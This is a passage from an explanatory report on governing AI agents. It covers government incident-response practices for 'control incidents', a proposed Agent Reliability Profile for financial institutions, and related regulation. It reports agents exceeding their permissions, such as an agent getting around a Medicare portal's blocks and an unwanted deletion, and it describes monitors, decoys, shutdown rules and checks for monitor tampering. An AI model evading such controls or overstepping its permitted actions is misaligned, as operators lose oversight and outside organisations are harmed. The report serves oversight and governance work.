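| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
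| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information with the public |

The five-country guidance appeared more than five months before this document, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents. The new document is narrower and deals mainly with what it calls control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

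The Medicare access fits this definition closely, because it happened during training and evaluation and nobody had told the agent to get around the portal's blocks. The deletion at PocketOS probably fits too, although PocketOS was using a commercial product and so was not among the main intended readers. If an agent restarted a pump because of an instruction hidden in a contractor's ticket, the agencies would treat the action as instructed and not as the primary cause of a control incident. An agent that set P-12 to 16 bar at a technician's request, using the old manual, would probably also fall outside the definition, because it would have made a dangerous mistake without breaking any control.

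At the start of an incident, investigators may not know whether an attacker was involved. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays this objection from an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust. The trace can help because it may contain the text that prompted the action and show where that text came from.

The first practice includes limits on access, single-use computing environments and restrictions on communication between agents. Operators should permit network access only to listed destinations where possible, and send the traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. A list of permitted websites might not have prevented the Medicare access, because an agent researching health spending could have had a legitimate reason to visit the portal. The gateway would have had to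 distinguish improper requests to the portal from legitimate ones.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the later stages. To detect incidents, operators define what each agent may do and can plant decoys that no agent should touch. They also prepare rules for shutting agents down, including rules for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. After an incident, they preserve the model and its environment for investigators. Before restarting, they check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. Lebanon24 adds that the practices include tamper-resistant logs, trusted timestamps and records of actions that the system refused. The records of refused actions would help investigators distinguish an agent that never tried a prohibited action from one that tried repeatedly and failed.

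### Affected third parties

In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (3 December), Parnes (2026) criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he may have a commercial interest in the subject, but the limitation he describes is real.

The document's eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties, and its second includes setting up a channel for them to report incidents to the developer. But most of the advice is for the organisation whose agent caused the incident. Services Australia, by contrast, ran a website that somebody else's agent had entered. It had no access to the trace, and OpenAI knew of the incident for about four weeks without telling it. A developer that followed the eighth practice would have contacted the agency, but the practice is voluntary, so it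 gives an affected organisation no right to prompt notice or to the evidence. Any such right would have to come from a law.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

None of this guidance gives companies a standard form for stating what a particular agent may do and supporting that statement with tests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September 2026, proposes one for banks and other financial institutions. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor. He and two co-authors are affiliated with MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that develops AI benchmarks and sponsors the proposal.

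A profile describes one deployment, meaning a specific model version with its software, tools, credentials and operating environment. A product with read-only access in a test environment therefore needs a different profile from the same product with access to live accounts. Hsu and colleagues write the scope of a profile as

*S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

where *T* is the degree of autonomy, *O* the setting in which the agent may work, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and *C* the controls around the agent. The full profile is

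*P* = {*S*, *E*, *F*, *V*, *I*}

*E* is the evidence and its origin, *F* the minimum results, *V* the conditions under which the profile remains valid, and *I* the details of the agent, issuer, method and signatures.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that examines warnings about possible money laundering:

| Part of the profile | Content |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4: the agent carries out several steps, and a person approves every material action |
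| Setting | Warnings about retail customers who may be splitting up deposits or moving money unusually fast |
| Permitted | Read case data, analyse transactions, draft a report and recommend a decision |
| Prohibited | Close a case, file a report with the authorities, contact a customer or freeze an account |
| Controls | Approval by an analyst, read-only access to customer data and a record that preserves the evidence |
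| Minimum results | No attempt at a prohibited decision, filing or customer contact, no invented facts, reliable recognition of cases outside the setting, and verified handling of customer data |
| Validity | One month, or until a material change to the model, tools, setting or controls |

Each part of the scope can be tested, and the agent can fail each test. If the profile prohibits closing cases but the agent's credentials allow it, the profile's claim is false. If analysts approve every recommendation within seconds and never change one, the agent moves up to level 3, whatever its settings. To measure the analysts' attention, testers can insert harmless but incorrect proposals and count how many the analysts catch. Anthropic used a similar method with dangerous commands, and its testers' results suggest that many agents described as level 2 would lose that classification.

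The profile also records whether each entry comes from a measurement, the system's configuration, a signed document or a statement by the person responsible, or has no evidence. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish between instrumented, inferred and declared links. If a bank's policy describes an agent as read-only but its credential allows changes, the profile shows the conflict.

There are three levels of assurance. At level 1, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings. At level 2, the bank runs its own tests on the agent, and at level 3, a qualified outsider runs the tests. The profile has four parts, autonomy, setting, actions and controls, and its overall level is the lowest level of any part. If an outsider tested the controls but the bank only asserted the agent's autonomy, the whole profile is at level 1.

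### Minimum results and separate scores

The bank has to set the minimum results, which Hsu and colleagues call floors, before it begins testing. Otherwise, it could see that an agent recognised 82% of the cases outside its setting and then declare 80% sufficient. If the agent misses a safety floor, the bank cannot issue the profile, however well the agent performs on average.

The profile lists each measure separately, without a combined total. Suppose an agent scores 0.98 for completed tasks, 0.96 for consistency, 0.97 for compliance with rules and 0.55 for recognising cases outside its setting. The last score means that the agent goes on working in nearly half of the cases where it should stop, which would not be apparent from the average of about 0.87.

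Several measures come from the Princeton study, including consistency and robustness. Hsu and colleagues also list some that deal more directly with safety:

- Attempted and blocked prohibited actions. If an agent attempts 40 prohibited payments and the controls stop 38, the controls intercept 95%. The number of attempts measures the agent, while the interception rate measures the controls. In the money-laundering example, an agent that attempts a prohibited filing misses its floor even if the controls stop it.
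- Time to safety. This can be understood as the time between a failure and the point at which the system is in a safe state. For a payment agent that loses its connection halfway through a transfer, the clock would run until it had completed or reversed the transfer.
- Completeness of records. If three of 100 test runs lack part of their trace, a result of no violations is fully supported for only 97 of them.

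The paper gives no formulas for these measures and doesn't specify how many times to repeat a test. The number of repeats matters because an agent that attempts no prohibited action in 100 independent runs could still have a true attempt rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Checking a draft for invented facts also requires judgement. The LLM judges in the FACTS benchmark missed many unsupported answers, so an agent could meet this floor because the judge failed to detect invented facts.

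The profile does not establish that the agent's data are authoritative. Hsu and colleagues leave data governance to other frameworks, but they recommend tests with outdated or inconsistent data, and their controls include making the agent cite evidence or refuse to answer. A bank could use such tests to check whether the agent follows an old policy, but it would still have to keep its own record of which policy applies.

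### Whether anyone has used it

Hsu and colleagues give illustrative examples rather than profiles of real deployments, and they describe compiling profiles for real agents as the next step. Their programme first tests whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. They would abandon the approach at the second stage if the simplest profiles proved too expensive or did not help anyone make decisions. Nobody has yet settled who would qualify as an independent assessor for level 3.

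The examples of agents already used in finance concern other systems. At the bank BNY, for instance, 20,000 employees are building agents on a shared platform. Profiling each agent separately would be slow, so Hsu and colleagues propose an additional profile for the platform, which sets an upper limit on what any agent built there can do. If one agent exceeds that limit, the platform's profile and every profile that depends on it become invalid. This makes many agents easier to assess, but a mistake in the platform's profile would affect all of them.

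Profiles would also be hard to keep valid. A change to the model that could alter the tested behaviour normally voids a profile, and the example profiles expire after a month in any case. A bank whose supplier updates its model often would spend much of its time retesting. Hsu and colleagues list which changes need only partial retesting as an open question.

### What financial supervisors require

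US bank supervisors currently ask for much less detail about individual agents than a profile would contain. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued SR 26-2, guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use. According to Hsu and colleagues, it excludes generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their broader risk-management practices. Banks therefore still have to manage the risks of their agents, but the guidance does not specify how to test an agent or what records to keep.

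Hsu and colleagues call the result a vacuum in supervisory expectations, which the profile would begin to fill. They designed the profile, so they have an interest in this conclusion, and they acknowledge that the exclusion gives banks more flexibility. If a supervisor adopted the profile, it could become an expectation that banks would find hard to ignore, but the paper does not report that any supervisor has adopted it.

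The Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners took another approach in July 2026 with *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a reference model that Hsu and colleagues do not describe as binding. Before an agent's action takes effect, software checks the agent's identity, its authority, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds. The software then decides what should happen to the action and records it in a tamper-evident log. A bank could use both SAFR, which controls each action as it occurs, and a profile, which documents the permitted limits and the evidence that the controls enforce them.

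### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes legal duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. They must also be appropriately accurate and robust, perform consistently in both respects, and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The Act lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures.

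These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as credit assessment, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act requires human oversight without defining degrees of autonomy, and provides no measure of a deployed agent's reliability. For example, a bank will have to keep logs for a credit agent, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate or number of repeated runs. The system's provider must choose a level of reliability and be able to justify it to a regulator.
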